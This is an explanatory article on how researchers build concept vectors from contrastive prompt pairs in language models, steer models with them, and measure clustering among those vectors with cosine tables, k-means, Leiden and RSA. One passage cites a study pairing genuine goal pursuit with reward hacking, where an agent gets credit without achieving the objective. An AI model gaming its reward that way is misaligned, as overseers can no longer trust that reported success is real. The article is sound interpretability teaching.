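# How contrastive prompts reveal concept clustering in the middle layers of language models

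## What are activations, middle layers and contrastive prompts?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. As it processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which carry information about the text's meaning as well as its words. To extract this information, researchers write contrastive prompts, which are two texts that differ in one concept, such as honesty, but are otherwise as similar as possible. They run the model on both, subtract one set of activations from the other, and treat the difference as a vector for the concept. Vectors for related concepts often point in similar directions, so the concepts form clusters. Researchers usually look for these clusters in the layers near the middle of the model.

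### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Given the unfinished sentence "Priya told her manager the", the model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("Priya" may become two), and looks up a starting list of numbers for each. At this stage the list for "the" contains no information about Priya or her manager.

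The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 36 layers, and OpenAI's older GPT-3 has 96. Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list at "the" can reflect that somebody is telling a superior something. A small network, the multilayer perceptron, then processes each token's list separately. Each part adds its result to the token's list. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It equals the starting list plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Here "truth" and "news" should both score well. The model picks a token, appends it and runs again.

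An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. If Priya's sentence has six tokens, Qwen3-8B computes 216 activations, six at each of its 36 layers. The middle layers are roughly the middle third, layers 13 to 24 in this model, where researchers have most often found concepts easiest to read.

Researchers look at directions in an activation rather than its individual numbers, which mean little on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every part of the model that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. The 500th number, for example, therefore has no special meaning.

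### Vectors, directions and cosine similarity

A list of two numbers is an arrow on a map. The vector (3, 4) means three steps east and four north, and its length is 5. The vector (6, 8) is twice as long but points the same way. When researchers ask whether two concepts are related they usually care about where the arrows point and ignore how long they are, and cosine similarity measures just that:

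cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), the result is 1. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), which point nearly the same way, it is 0.96. The arrow (4, −3) stands at a right angle to (3, 4) and gives 0, while (−3, −4) points the opposite way and gives −1.

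Cosine is calculated the same way for lists of thousands of numbers, but a much smaller value is enough to stand out from chance. Two random arrows on a flat map often have a large cosine, while in thousands of dimensions almost every random pair is close to a right angle. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) puts the typical cosine between unrelated directions at about ±0.017 in a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so a cosine of 0.3 is far outside chance. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compares the vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B, a Google model whose activations have 5,376 numbers each. The average cosine between two concept vectors was 0.032, but the standard deviation was 0.281, about twenty times what random arrows with that many numbers would produce. Many pairs of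 concept vectors must therefore be much closer together, or further apart, than random arrows would be, though this figure doesn't show whether meaning is the reason.

### Why a pair tells more than a single prompt

Suppose two texts are about Priya, who has sent an invoice to the wrong customer. In one, she tells her manager before lunch. In the other, she deletes the email before lunch and says nothing. These texts form a contrastive pair, and its two poles are admitting the error and hiding it.

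Either text alone would be a poor guide to honesty, because its activation also reflects invoices, offices, the past tense, English prose and a woman called Priya, and nothing in the list of numbers marks which part is which. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, one for how much the text concerns office life and one for how honest the person in it is. Priya's honest text gives (5, 2) and her dishonest text (5, −1). A second pair, about a child who breaks a window, gives (−4, 2) for owning up and (−4, −1) for blaming the dog. The two honest texts have a cosine of −0.66, so they look like near opposites, because their office-life numbers are large and have opposite signs. Subtracting the dishonest activation from the honest one in each pair removes the setting and gives (0, 3) both times, so the two differences have a cosine of 1.

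Real activations have no labelled axes, and no real pair cancels so neatly. A prompt about telling a manager and one about deleting an email differ in vocabulary as well as in honesty. A difference between the two sides other than the concept under study is called a confound. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) answered each of many questions with both "Yes" and "No", so that one text in each pair was true and the other false. The final word was a confound, because it also differed within each pair. They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No", which removed what the last word contributed on average and left differences in truth.

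The choice of opposite also determines which concept the vector represents. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) give the example of calm. A vector that contrasts calm with the average of many other emotions, most of them unpleasant, largely tracks the general difference between pleasant and unpleasant, while one that contrasts calm with anxiety tracks the narrower difference between those two emotions. They therefore treat the pair, rather than the single word, as the unit of study.

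### The linear representation hypothesis

Subtracting activations only makes sense if concepts correspond to directions. The linear representation hypothesis is that they do. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a version in which each concept has its own vector, and an activation is the sum of the vectors for all the concepts present. An activation can then lie far along many directions at once. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the activation for the Matterhorn would lie far along the directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak.

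The linear representation hypothesis remains unproven, but *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found that a large share of the work it covered assumes the hypothesis to justify a method. The survey counted 16 papers that used the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by the end of 2025. It separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form is false, because researchers have found models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because it allows for exceptions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same.

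Lee and colleagues would replace the general question with a local one, which is whether a particular concept is linear in a particular model, at a particular layer, on particular texts. They recount an experiment by Neel Nanda and others that supports this change. The team used probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input, to study a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes could tell black stones from white only 62 to 75% of the time. When the researchers instead described the stones on the same board as "my stone" and "your stone", the probes reached 99% accuracy at the fourth of seven layers.

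Lee and colleagues review mathematical arguments for linear structure, but these apply to a model's last layer. The evidence for directions in the middle layers therefore comes from experiments.

### Where the method came from

Subtracting one representation from another goes back to word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that earlier systems gave to whole words. In 2013 Tomáš Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig reported regularities such as "king" minus "queen" being close to "man" minus "woman". GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in early tests but under 30% on a larger benchmark, according to Lee and colleagues. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, judged the standard test flawed but still found real regularities in several sets of vectors. Burns and colleagues later applied pairing to whole statements. Their method,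 contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values, without using human labels. It answered yes-no questions with 71.2% accuracy on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) found that without labels, searches of this type in some settings picked up another prominent feature of the text instead of knowledge.

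Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (August 2023). Using just one pair of prompts, they subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to a model's activations while it wrote, which is now called steering. The model then continued the prompt "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. In *Representation Engineering* (October 2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues set out a wider programme of reading concepts from activations and controlling the model through them. They noted that pairs work better when the two texts are alike in all but the target concept. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (December 2023, often cited as Rimsky et al., 2024), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues replaced the single pair with an average over hundreds of pairs. The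 two texts in each pair were the same multiple-choice question with different answer letters at the end, so they differed in a single token.

Researchers used to collect matched texts by hand, which limited such studies to a few concepts at a time. Language models now write these texts. Scherbakov and colleagues gave two models a one-sentence description of each contrast and had them produce about 2.07 million stories for 1,036 pairs of concepts, for roughly $500 in total.

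### Three claims that readers often merge

Reports about concept vectors tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a concept can be read from activations, that related concepts lie near one another, and that the model uses that arrangement when it generates text.

Reading is the easiest to establish. A researcher makes a vector from some texts and checks whether it sorts new ones. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Scherbakov and colleagues used 128 stories for each pole, and their vectors reached a median AUROC between 0.985 and 0.997, depending on the model. They acknowledge that a high reading can come from a neighbouring or correlated direction, so it is evidence for the concept but not proof.

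Being able to read two concepts from a model's activations doesn't show that their vectors are near each other. If honesty were the direction (0, 1) and kindness the direction (1, 0), a researcher could read both perfectly and the cosine between them would still be 0. Gangloff found a real example in mathematics of information that can be read from activations but doesn't appear in how concept vectors are arranged. Every metric space is a topological space, but the reverse does not hold. Concept vectors for such structures reflected how close two of them are in a graph of definitions, but not which one includes the other. A probe on the same models' activations could still tell whether a given object was an instance of a given structure, so the models contained information about inclusion that the arrangement of the vectors did not reflect.

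Zou and colleagues state that reading methods show only correlation, and that a causal claim, such as that a model uses a concept, needs an experiment that stimulates or suppresses the activity and measures the effect. Gangloff's results show why such experiments are needed. He added the vectors of 53 mathematical concepts to a 7-billion-parameter model as it answered questions such as how many seconds there are in a week. For 36 of them, the generated text scored higher on the concept's own vector. However, the concept's name appeared at most 0.01 times per hundred words, with or without the vector.

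Successful steering does not by itself show that the arrangement of concepts affects the output. If adding an honesty vector makes a model's answers more honest, then that direction affects the output, but the position of honesty relative to candour or loyalty may still have no effect. Evidence about the arrangement would have to involve several concepts at once. For example, a push towards honesty should also make the text more candid if candour lies close to honesty, and should have no effect on punctuality if punctuality lies at a right angle to it.

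## How do paired prompts produce a vector for a concept?

To make a vector for honesty from many pairs of texts, a researcher averages the activations on each side and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(concept) − mean(contrast)

Researchers call the resulting vector the difference in means. Its quality depends mostly on which texts go into the two sets and where in each text the researcher reads the activations.

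### The steps in order

Researchers first define the concept and its contrast. "Honesty" alone is too vague, because honest people differ from liars in one way and from tactful people in another. Scherbakov and colleagues used more specific pairs, one of which contrasts genuine goal pursuit with reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a system scores success). In its description, one agent works towards the intended objective while another gets the credit without achieving it.

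The next step is to generate the texts. Scherbakov and colleagues had a language model invent a setup, with a protagonist and some fixed circumstances, and then write both stories from it. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had the model under study write the texts. For each concept, GPT-5 produced five pairs of opposing instructions and 100 questions, and the model under study answered every question under both instructions of every pair. This gave 500 differences per concept at each layer.

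Each token has its own activation, so the third step is to choose which tokens will represent the whole text. Some researchers use the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. Others average over the tokens of the answer. In multiple-choice tests, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used the token of the answer letter. They randomised whether A or B showed the behaviour, so the letter would not be a confound. Scherbakov and colleagues averaged over each story from the 51st token on, probably because stories with the same setup begin alike. They averaged within each story first, so long stories counted no more than short ones.

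The token position affects the result. Robertson and colleagues got better steering from vectors averaged over the answer, but vectors from the last prompt token better predicted which layers would steer well. In 21 of 60 combinations of model and concept, the layers at which the 500 differences agreed most were nearly unrelated between the two positions.

The researcher then records the activations and makes a separate vector for each layer, because a concept's direction changes from layer to layer. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured this change for 17 concepts in 29 models. He divided each model's layers into stretches, each around a peak in the separation between the two sets of activations, and compared the concept's direction at the start and end of each stretch. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.285, whereas estimation error alone would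 have given about 0.970. A vector from layer 12 may therefore represent the same concept poorly at layer 20.

### A worked subtraction

Suppose activations have three numbers and there are two pairs of texts, one about Priya's invoice and one about the child who broke a window. Priya's honest text gives (3, 1, 2) and her dishonest one (1, 1, 2). The child's honest text gives (4, 3, 0) and the dishonest one (2, 2, 0). The averages are

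- honest: (3.5, 2, 1)
- dishonest: (1.5, 1.5, 1)

and the difference is (2, 0.5, 0).

The third number reflects the topic, which is 2 for office life and 0 for broken windows. It is the same for both texts in a pair, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The first number represents the concept and is 2 higher in both honest texts. The 0.5 in the middle arises because the child's honest text happened to have more of something else, perhaps politeness, and averaging the two pairs only halved that excess. The vector's cosine with a pure honesty direction of (1, 0, 0) is 0.97.

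More pairs would shrink the 0.5 if the honest text were more polite in some pairs and less polite in others. If it were more polite in every pair, a thousand pairs would give a very precise estimate of a vector that mixes honesty with politeness.

Subtracting within each pair and then averaging gives the same answer, since the differences (2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0) also average to (2, 0.5, 0). The result therefore doesn't depend on which texts are paired together. Matching helps because it gives both sets the same topics, characters and settings in equal amounts.

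The situation a story describes accounts for a large part of its activations. For each pair of stories, Scherbakov and colleagues compared the vector between the two poles with a vector for the situation the stories share, computed as the average of the two poles minus the average of all stories. The two vectors were about equally long in the middle layers and nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.00. The angle is weaker evidence than it seems that subtracting one pole from the other removes the shared situation, because the vectors are at right angles whenever the two poles are equally far from the average of all stories.

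### An opposite, a neutral text or the average of everything else

The vector for calm depends on whether calm texts are contrasted with anxious texts, the average of many other emotions, or text without any emotion. Suppose an activation has three numbers that measure how pleasant a text is, how agitated it is, and how much emotion of any kind it contains. Calm texts might average (2, −2, 3).

| Contrast | Its average activation | Calm minus the contrast | What the vector mostly tracks |
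|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | (−1, 4, 3) | (3, −6, 0) | Settled or agitated |
| Neutral text | (0, 0, 0) | (2, −2, 3) | Presence of emotion, mixed with its kind |
| Many other emotions | (−4, 0, 3) | (6, −2, 0) | Pleasant or unpleasant |

All three vectors represent calm, but the cosines between them are only 0.61 to 0.71. If one study contrasted calm with anxiety and another contrasted it with neutral text, their results could differ on which concepts lie near calm, even if both were done correctly.

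A neutral contrast suits concepts that have no natural opposite. One of the 20 ways of answering that Robertson and colleagues studied is to bring the Golden Gate Bridge into every topic, and the only plausible contrast is to leave the bridge out. Henry likewise compared sentences that express a concept with matched sentences that don't. The drawback is that every emotion differs from neutral text in being an emotion, so emotion vectors made this way share a component and look more alike than the emotions are (third number in the table).

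Subtracting the average of many concepts removes that shared component, and the researcher doesn't have to find an opposite. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used this method for emotions. But the vector then depends on which concepts are in the list. If the other emotions in the example were balanced between pleasant and unpleasant, their average would be (0, 0, 3), and calm minus that average would be (2, −2, 0), which tracks agitation as much as pleasantness. Scherbakov and colleagues also object that when a model writes the texts for each emotion separately, the vectors can pick up differences in topic and style. Removing the directions along which neutral texts vary reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

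They therefore chose named opposites, which also have a drawback. A vector between calm and anxiety places every text on a single scale. A text's score is found by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the vector and adding the results. In the example, calm texts score 18, neutral texts 0 and anxious texts −27. A text about an excited child might be (4, 4, 3) and score −12, well towards the anxious end, though nobody in it is anxious. A low score means only that a text resembles anxiety more than calm in the respects in which those two differ.

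### Principal components and classifiers

Principal component analysis is one of two common alternatives to difference in means. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The result depends on whether the researcher first subtracts the average. The worked example had the differences (2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0). Without this subtraction, the first principal component points along (0.97, 0.26, 0), almost the same direction as the difference in means. Subtracting the average leaves (0, −0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0), so the first component becomes (0, 1, 0), which captures only the accidental difference.

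The same thing happens in real models. For eight concepts in Gemma 3 27B, Robertson and colleagues averaged the differences for each question, subtracted the overall average, and took the main direction that remained. Its cosine with the difference in means was only 0.04 to 0.12, and steering with it scored 18.8 points lower on a 100-point scale. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) note that when the analysis is applied to the activations themselves, the direction of greatest variation also need not be the one that separates the two poles.

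The other alternative is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and use its weights as the vector. Im and Li consider an ideal case in which every pair differs by the same vector, so the average difference is exactly that vector. The classifier's vector points in roughly the right direction but is much shorter, and with few examples its direction may also be less accurate. The shorter length weakens steering but doesn't affect cosine similarities.

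### How many stories does a stable vector need?

Scherbakov and colleagues' study, from October 2026, used a design that can test how reliable such vectors are. They sorted their 1,036 pairs of concepts into 148 classes, ranging from compassion and cruelty to styles of planning. For each pair, two models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote stories in English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German and in ten genres, including diaries, fables, news reports and memos. Ten setups for each combination of model, language and genre gave 1,000 stories for each side of a pair. They then recorded activations in six models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b, each before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

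They built vectors from small samples of stories, then measured how well each vector sorted new stories and how closely it matched a second vector built from different stories about the same pair.

| Stories per pole | Median AUROC on new stories | Cosine between independently built vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.39 to 0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985 to 0.997 | 0.91 to 0.93 |

A vector built from eight stories therefore sorts new stories well, even though its direction is still largely noise. A rough explanation is that each vector is the true difference plus a random error that shrinks as the number of stories, n, grows. Two independent vectors should then have a cosine of about 1 / (1 + r/n), where r measures how widely single stories scatter. A cosine of 0.43 at n = 8 implies that r is about 10.6, and the formula gives 0.92 at n = 128, in line with the measurements. At n = 8, each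 vector has a cosine of about 0.66 with the true direction. This is enough to rank most honest stories above most dishonest ones, because the error is spread over thousands of dimensions and mostly averages out in the score.

Eight stories per concept are too few for comparing concepts. If two concepts' true directions have a cosine of 0.9, vectors made from eight stories each would have a cosine of only about 0.39, because their random errors point in unrelated directions. A study with few texts per concept can therefore miss clusters, even when its classification scores are high.

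The cosine rose to between 0.994 and 0.995 with two separate halves of the full set, each containing 500 stories per pole. The formula predicts only 0.98. These halves kept stories with the same setup together, whereas the smaller samples drew the two poles independently. Matching the stories this way probably removes much of the error.

Some concepts needed more stories than others, and these were largely the same concepts across the three model families. All five pairs about leadership styles were in the third that settled fastest. All six about honour, shame and saving face were in the slowest third, as were at least six of the seven about classical moral dilemmas. Pairs whose two poles use similar words tended to settle slowly.

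The team also left out one language, genre or writing model at a time, built the vector from the rest, and tested it on what they had left out. Median AUROC was at least 0.993 in every case, but the vector's direction varied more. A vector from the omitted language had a median cosine of about 0.95 with the vector from the other four, and for genres the figure was about 0.92. For the two writing models it was only 0.87, even though each of those vectors came from 500 stories per pole, compared with 200 for a single language and 100 for a single genre. If chance were the only source of disagreement, the writing models should have agreed best, because they had the most stories. The choice of writing model therefore affects the vector in a way that more stories from the same model wouldn't remove.

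All of these tests used synthetic stories. To check ordinary text, Scherbakov and colleagues searched 128,000 chatbot conversations and 128,000 web passages for the texts that scored highest on each pole. Another model judged whether the highlighted words clearly expressed the concept, and it accepted 49 to 54% of the texts. Every pair had at least one accepted example in each model family, but a high score on a web page is much less certain evidence of a concept than one would expect from the story results.

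### The effect of prompt format

Scherbakov and colleagues presented the same story in five formats: on its own, after a line naming both poles, as a user message, as the assistant's reply to a request for a short story, and as the assistant's reply to a request that named both poles. In every format, they averaged over only the story's tokens. In Qwen3-8B, the average cosine similarity between vectors from different formats ranged from 0.918 to 0.972.

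The added words are the same on both sides of a pair, so they would cancel exactly if they added a fixed amount to every activation. Small differences remain because the preceding words affect how the model processes the story. These differences were largest for concepts about how an answer is presented, such as verbosity versus terseness, or mentioning one's training versus avoiding the subject. The vector for comforting versus tormenting hardly changed. The changes were also similar across concepts, with ten directions accounting for 71 to 75% of them. The researchers attribute the changes to the new format altering the text's register, which shifts the direction of vectors that partly encode register.

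In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven types of prompt and found that the resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, although all seven steered the model the intended way on average. This is compatible with the finding of Scherbakov and colleagues, who changed only the frame around identical stories and averaged over hundreds of tokens, which leaves much less room for the vectors to differ. Their result supports ignoring small changes of format, but doesn't show that any reasonable way of prompting for honesty will give the same vector.

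### When is one vector enough?

The average shift in activation may not match the shift for any single answer. Suppose that being humorous moves the activation along (1, 0) for half of all questions and along (0, 1) for the other half. The average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with either direction. Adding more questions would make this average more stable, but no closer to the shift for a single answer.

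Robertson and colleagues designed a measure for this problem, which they call granularity:

G = γ / A

Here A is the average cosine between all the differences for a concept, and γ is the average cosine between differences from the same question but different pairs of instructions. In the example, γ is 1 because the differences for any one question all point in the same direction. A is about 0.5 because half of all comparisons are between differences at right angles. G is therefore about 2. A G near 1 means the direction is about as consistent across questions as within them. A G below 1 means the wording of the instructions changed the direction more than the question did.

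Across 20 concepts and three models, actual values ranged from 0.73 to 1.30, so no concept was as badly split as the example. Hallucinating, defined as giving confident false information, was among the most consistent concepts, and filling answers with numbers was among the least consistent. In a separate analysis of the variation in direction, the question accounted for 42% on average, the pair of instructions for 16%, and particular combinations of the two for the remaining 42%. Concepts that depended heavily on the question in one model tended to do so in the others, which suggests that this dependence comes more from the concept than from the individual model.

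Higher granularity was loosely associated with worse steering (rank correlation −0.46). In Gemma 3 27B, constantly citing books and news outlets was the concept with the highest granularity, yet a single vector still steered it to a score of 87.6 out of 100. Self-deprecation, with a granularity of almost exactly 1, reached only 76.2. Robertson and colleagues conclude that a useful single vector usually exists, but that for some concepts finding it takes a longer search over layers and strengths.

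Part of the disagreement comes from the texts, and researchers can sometimes correct it. A few pairs with very large differences can dominate an average, and scaling every difference to the same length before averaging prevents this. In Gemma 3 27B, this raised the score for the Golden Gate Bridge vector by 6.5 points. Dropping instruction pairs that are inconsistent with the rest is riskier. For hallucination, it raised the score by 3.2 points in the small Gemma 2 2B but made steering slightly worse in Gemma 3 27B.

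A simpler check is to compute the cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) applies this check to 36 datasets of 250 pairs each. The differences pointed in much the same direction as their average in the six datasets where steering worked best, but they were scattered in the six where it worked worst, with some at right angles to the average. Anyone who reports a cosine between two concept vectors could also report the result of this check, since two averages can point in similar directions even when the differences behind them do not.

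### Shifts, rotations and regrouping

Adding a difference in means moves every activation by the same amount in the same direction. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, tested how much of a prompt's effect such a shift can explain. In one experiment, they gave language models 1,920 short stories combining eight emotions with eight topics. They asked about each story's topic and then its emotion, and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. They then looked for a single rule to turn the activations under the topic question into those under the emotion question, and tested it on stories they had held back.

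They tried five kinds of rule, each more flexible than the last. The simplest is a shift, and the best shift is exactly the difference in means. The second also allows rotation (or reflection) and one overall change of scale. The third can stretch each axis by a different amount after the rotation. The fourth, an affine map, can mix the numbers in any linear way before shifting them, and the fifth is a small neural network. Across three language models, three models that also take images, and six datasets, the shift explained the largest share of the change, and the affine map added the next largest.

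However, shifting every text by the same vector does not change the distances between texts. Suppose two numbers represent each story, the first for its topic and the second for its emotion. A joyful story about work is at (4, 1), a sad one about work is at (4, −1), and a joyful one about travel is at (−4, 1). The two work stories are 2 apart, and the two joyful stories are 8 apart. Adding the same vector to all three changes neither distance. Dividing the first number by 4 and multiplying the second by 4 puts the joyful stories 2 apart and the work stories 8 apart, so the stories now group by emotion instead of topic.

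Real prompts regroup texts in this way. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte asked about emotion, stories with the same emotion moved closer together, especially in the later layers. The affine map was the first of the five rules to nearly reproduce the new grouping. The researchers also ran the model with the first question, replaced one activation with the one a rule predicted for the second question, and let the model continue. The shift alone moved many answers towards the second question, and the more flexible rules moved them further.

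These experiments changed the question and kept the stories the same, whereas most contrastive pairs change the content of the text. The results are therefore most relevant to vectors made from opposing instructions, like those of Robertson and colleagues. For these vectors, the difference in means captures the largest single part of an instruction's effect on the activations, but it leaves out any change in which texts the model represents as similar.

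## How is clustering among concept vectors measured?

Once every concept has a vector, the researcher computes the cosine similarity between each pair of vectors and arranges the results in a table. For 171 concepts there are 14,535 different cosines, too many to find the groups by eye, so researchers use clustering algorithms. Here is a small table with invented numbers:

| | Honesty | Candour | Kindness | Warmth | Punctuality |
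|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Candour | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Kindness | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Warmth | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Punctuality | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

### Three ways to form groups

Agglomerative clustering starts with each concept in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. Honesty and candour merge first, at a cosine of 0.9, followed by kindness and warmth, at 0.8. Researchers often measure the similarity between two groups by averaging all the cosines between their members. This gives 0.3 for the two pairs, so they merge next, and punctuality joins last, at 0.1. The merges form a tree, and the number of clusters depends on where the researcher cuts it. Cutting at 0.5 leaves three clusters, while cutting at 0.2 leaves two. The algorithm produces a tree for any table, even one with no groups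 in it. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014), a guide for brain researchers, therefore points out that this method assumes some categories exist.

In k-means, the researcher chooses the number of clusters, k, in advance. The algorithm places k centres among the vectors, often at random, and assigns each vector to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its vectors and repeats both steps until no vector changes cluster. Different starting centres can give different clusters. The algorithm uses ordinary distance, but if all vectors have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine, so the nearest vectors are also those with the highest cosine. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used k-means to cluster vectors for 171 emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large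 Language Model*. They tried several values of k and reported the clusters for k = 10, which they found easy to interpret.

Community detection works on a network instead of the full table. The researcher lists each concept's nearest neighbours, for example the 15 with the highest cosines, and links two concepts if each is on the other's list. An algorithm then searches for groups with more links inside them than chance would produce. A common score for a division into groups is modularity:

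H = (1/2m) Σ (e − γK²/2m)

The sum runs over the groups, and m is the number of links in the network. For each group, e is twice the number of links inside it, and K is the total number of link ends its members have. The researcher chooses the resolution, γ. Suppose six concepts form two triangles joined by a single link. With γ = 1, splitting the triangles into two groups scores 0.36 and putting them in one group scores 0, so they separate. With γ = 0.2, the scores are 0.76 and 0.80, so they merge.

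The Leiden algorithm, which Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018) introduced in *From Louvain to Leiden*, searches for a high score in steps:

1. Put every concept in its own group.
2. Move concepts one at a time to other groups wherever this raises the score.
3. Within each group, start again from single concepts and merge only those that are well connected, which can split the group.
4. Treat each of the resulting groups as a single point and repeat the process on the smaller network.

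The older Louvain algorithm lacks the third step, and Traag and colleagues found that up to 16% of its groups were internally disconnected. Leiden guarantees connected groups, but it is partly random, so two runs can produce different groups.

Scherbakov and colleagues applied Leiden to their 1,036 concept vectors and their negatives, which point towards the opposite poles. They report 25 communities with 15 neighbours per vector and 30 communities with 30 neighbours. More neighbours usually give fewer, larger groups, so another setting probably differed too. Neither number measures how many kinds of concept the model has.

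### Choosing the number of clusters

A common way to compare different numbers of clusters is the silhouette score. For each item, a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the item is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and a score near 0 means it is on the border between clusters. The distances in this example are one minus the cosines in the table above. If honesty and candour form one cluster and kindness and warmth another, honesty has a = 0.1 and b = 0.65, so it scores 0.85. If all four form a single cluster, honesty's score falls to 0.42.

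Activations can contain finer distinctions than the number of clusters with the highest silhouette suggests. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) recorded activations from seven models on 36,308 Reddit comments, each labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral, and ran k-means with every k from 2 to 35. The silhouette was highest at k = 2 in all seven models, and those two clusters roughly separated positive from negative emotions. But agreement with the 28 labels kept rising as k grew, and reached 95% of its maximum only at 13 to 17 clusters. Linear classifiers could also recover much of the finer information.

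Iyer and colleagues clustered individual comments rather than concept vectors, so common emotions had more influence. Their data had 12,823 neutral comments and 39 about grief. Clustering one vector per concept avoids this problem, but the result depends on the researcher's list of concepts. A list with 40 words for fear and two for pride will probably produce several clusters of fear.

### Comparing two models through their tables

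A cosine between vectors from two different models has no useful meaning, because the 500th number in one model's activations has no relation to the 500th in the other's. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead compares tables of cosines, each calculated between concept vectors from the same model. The researcher makes a table for each model using the same concepts, lists the cosines in the same order, leaving out duplicates and the diagonal, and calculates the correlation between the two lists.

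Suppose that in one model the cosine is 0.8 between honesty and candour, 0.2 between honesty and punctuality, and 0.1 between candour and punctuality. In a second model, the same three cosines are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Their order is the same in both models, so the rank correlation is 1. Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations because there is usually no reason to expect the similarities in the two tables to be linearly related. To test whether a correlation could be due to chance, a researcher can shuffle the concept names in one table many times and recalculate the correlation each time.

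Scherbakov and colleagues used RSA to compare Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b, whose tables each contain 536,130 different cosines. They also compared each concept's row of cosines between models. The median rank correlation was 0.987, so concepts had nearly the same neighbours in all three models. One of the lowest values, 0.868, was for the concept of giving exact closed-form solutions. All three models processed the same stories, so some of this agreement may come from the stories.

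RSA can also miss what two models have in common. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes small networks trained on an easy task, a hard task or both. The networks trained on both looked very similar under RSA to those trained only on the easy task, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard task didn't look particularly similar even to each other. High agreement between two tables is therefore evidence mainly about the features that account for most of the variation in the activations.

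### A false grouping, and what centring does to it

The vectors (10, 1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, −1, −1) have cosines of 0.98 to 0.99 with one another, so they look like a tight cluster. Almost all of this similarity comes from their shared first coordinate of 10. Centring the vectors, which means subtracting their average of (10, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, −1). The cosines are now 0, −0.71 and −0.71, so the vectors no longer form a cluster.

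Gangloff found the same effect in real concept vectors. When he made vectors for 136 mathematical concepts by subtracting a single set of contrast texts, the average cosine between two concepts was about 0.7 to 0.8. When he instead centred the vectors, by subtracting the average of all the concepts, the average cosine was 0.00. Centring also changed how texts scored on the vectors. In one 7-billion-parameter model, he scored texts about a mathematical structure on the vector for a more general structure that includes it, and on the vector for an unrelated structure. Before centring, the texts scored 96% as high on the general structure as texts about that structure did, and 86% as high on the unrelated one. After centring, the figures were 76% and −3%.

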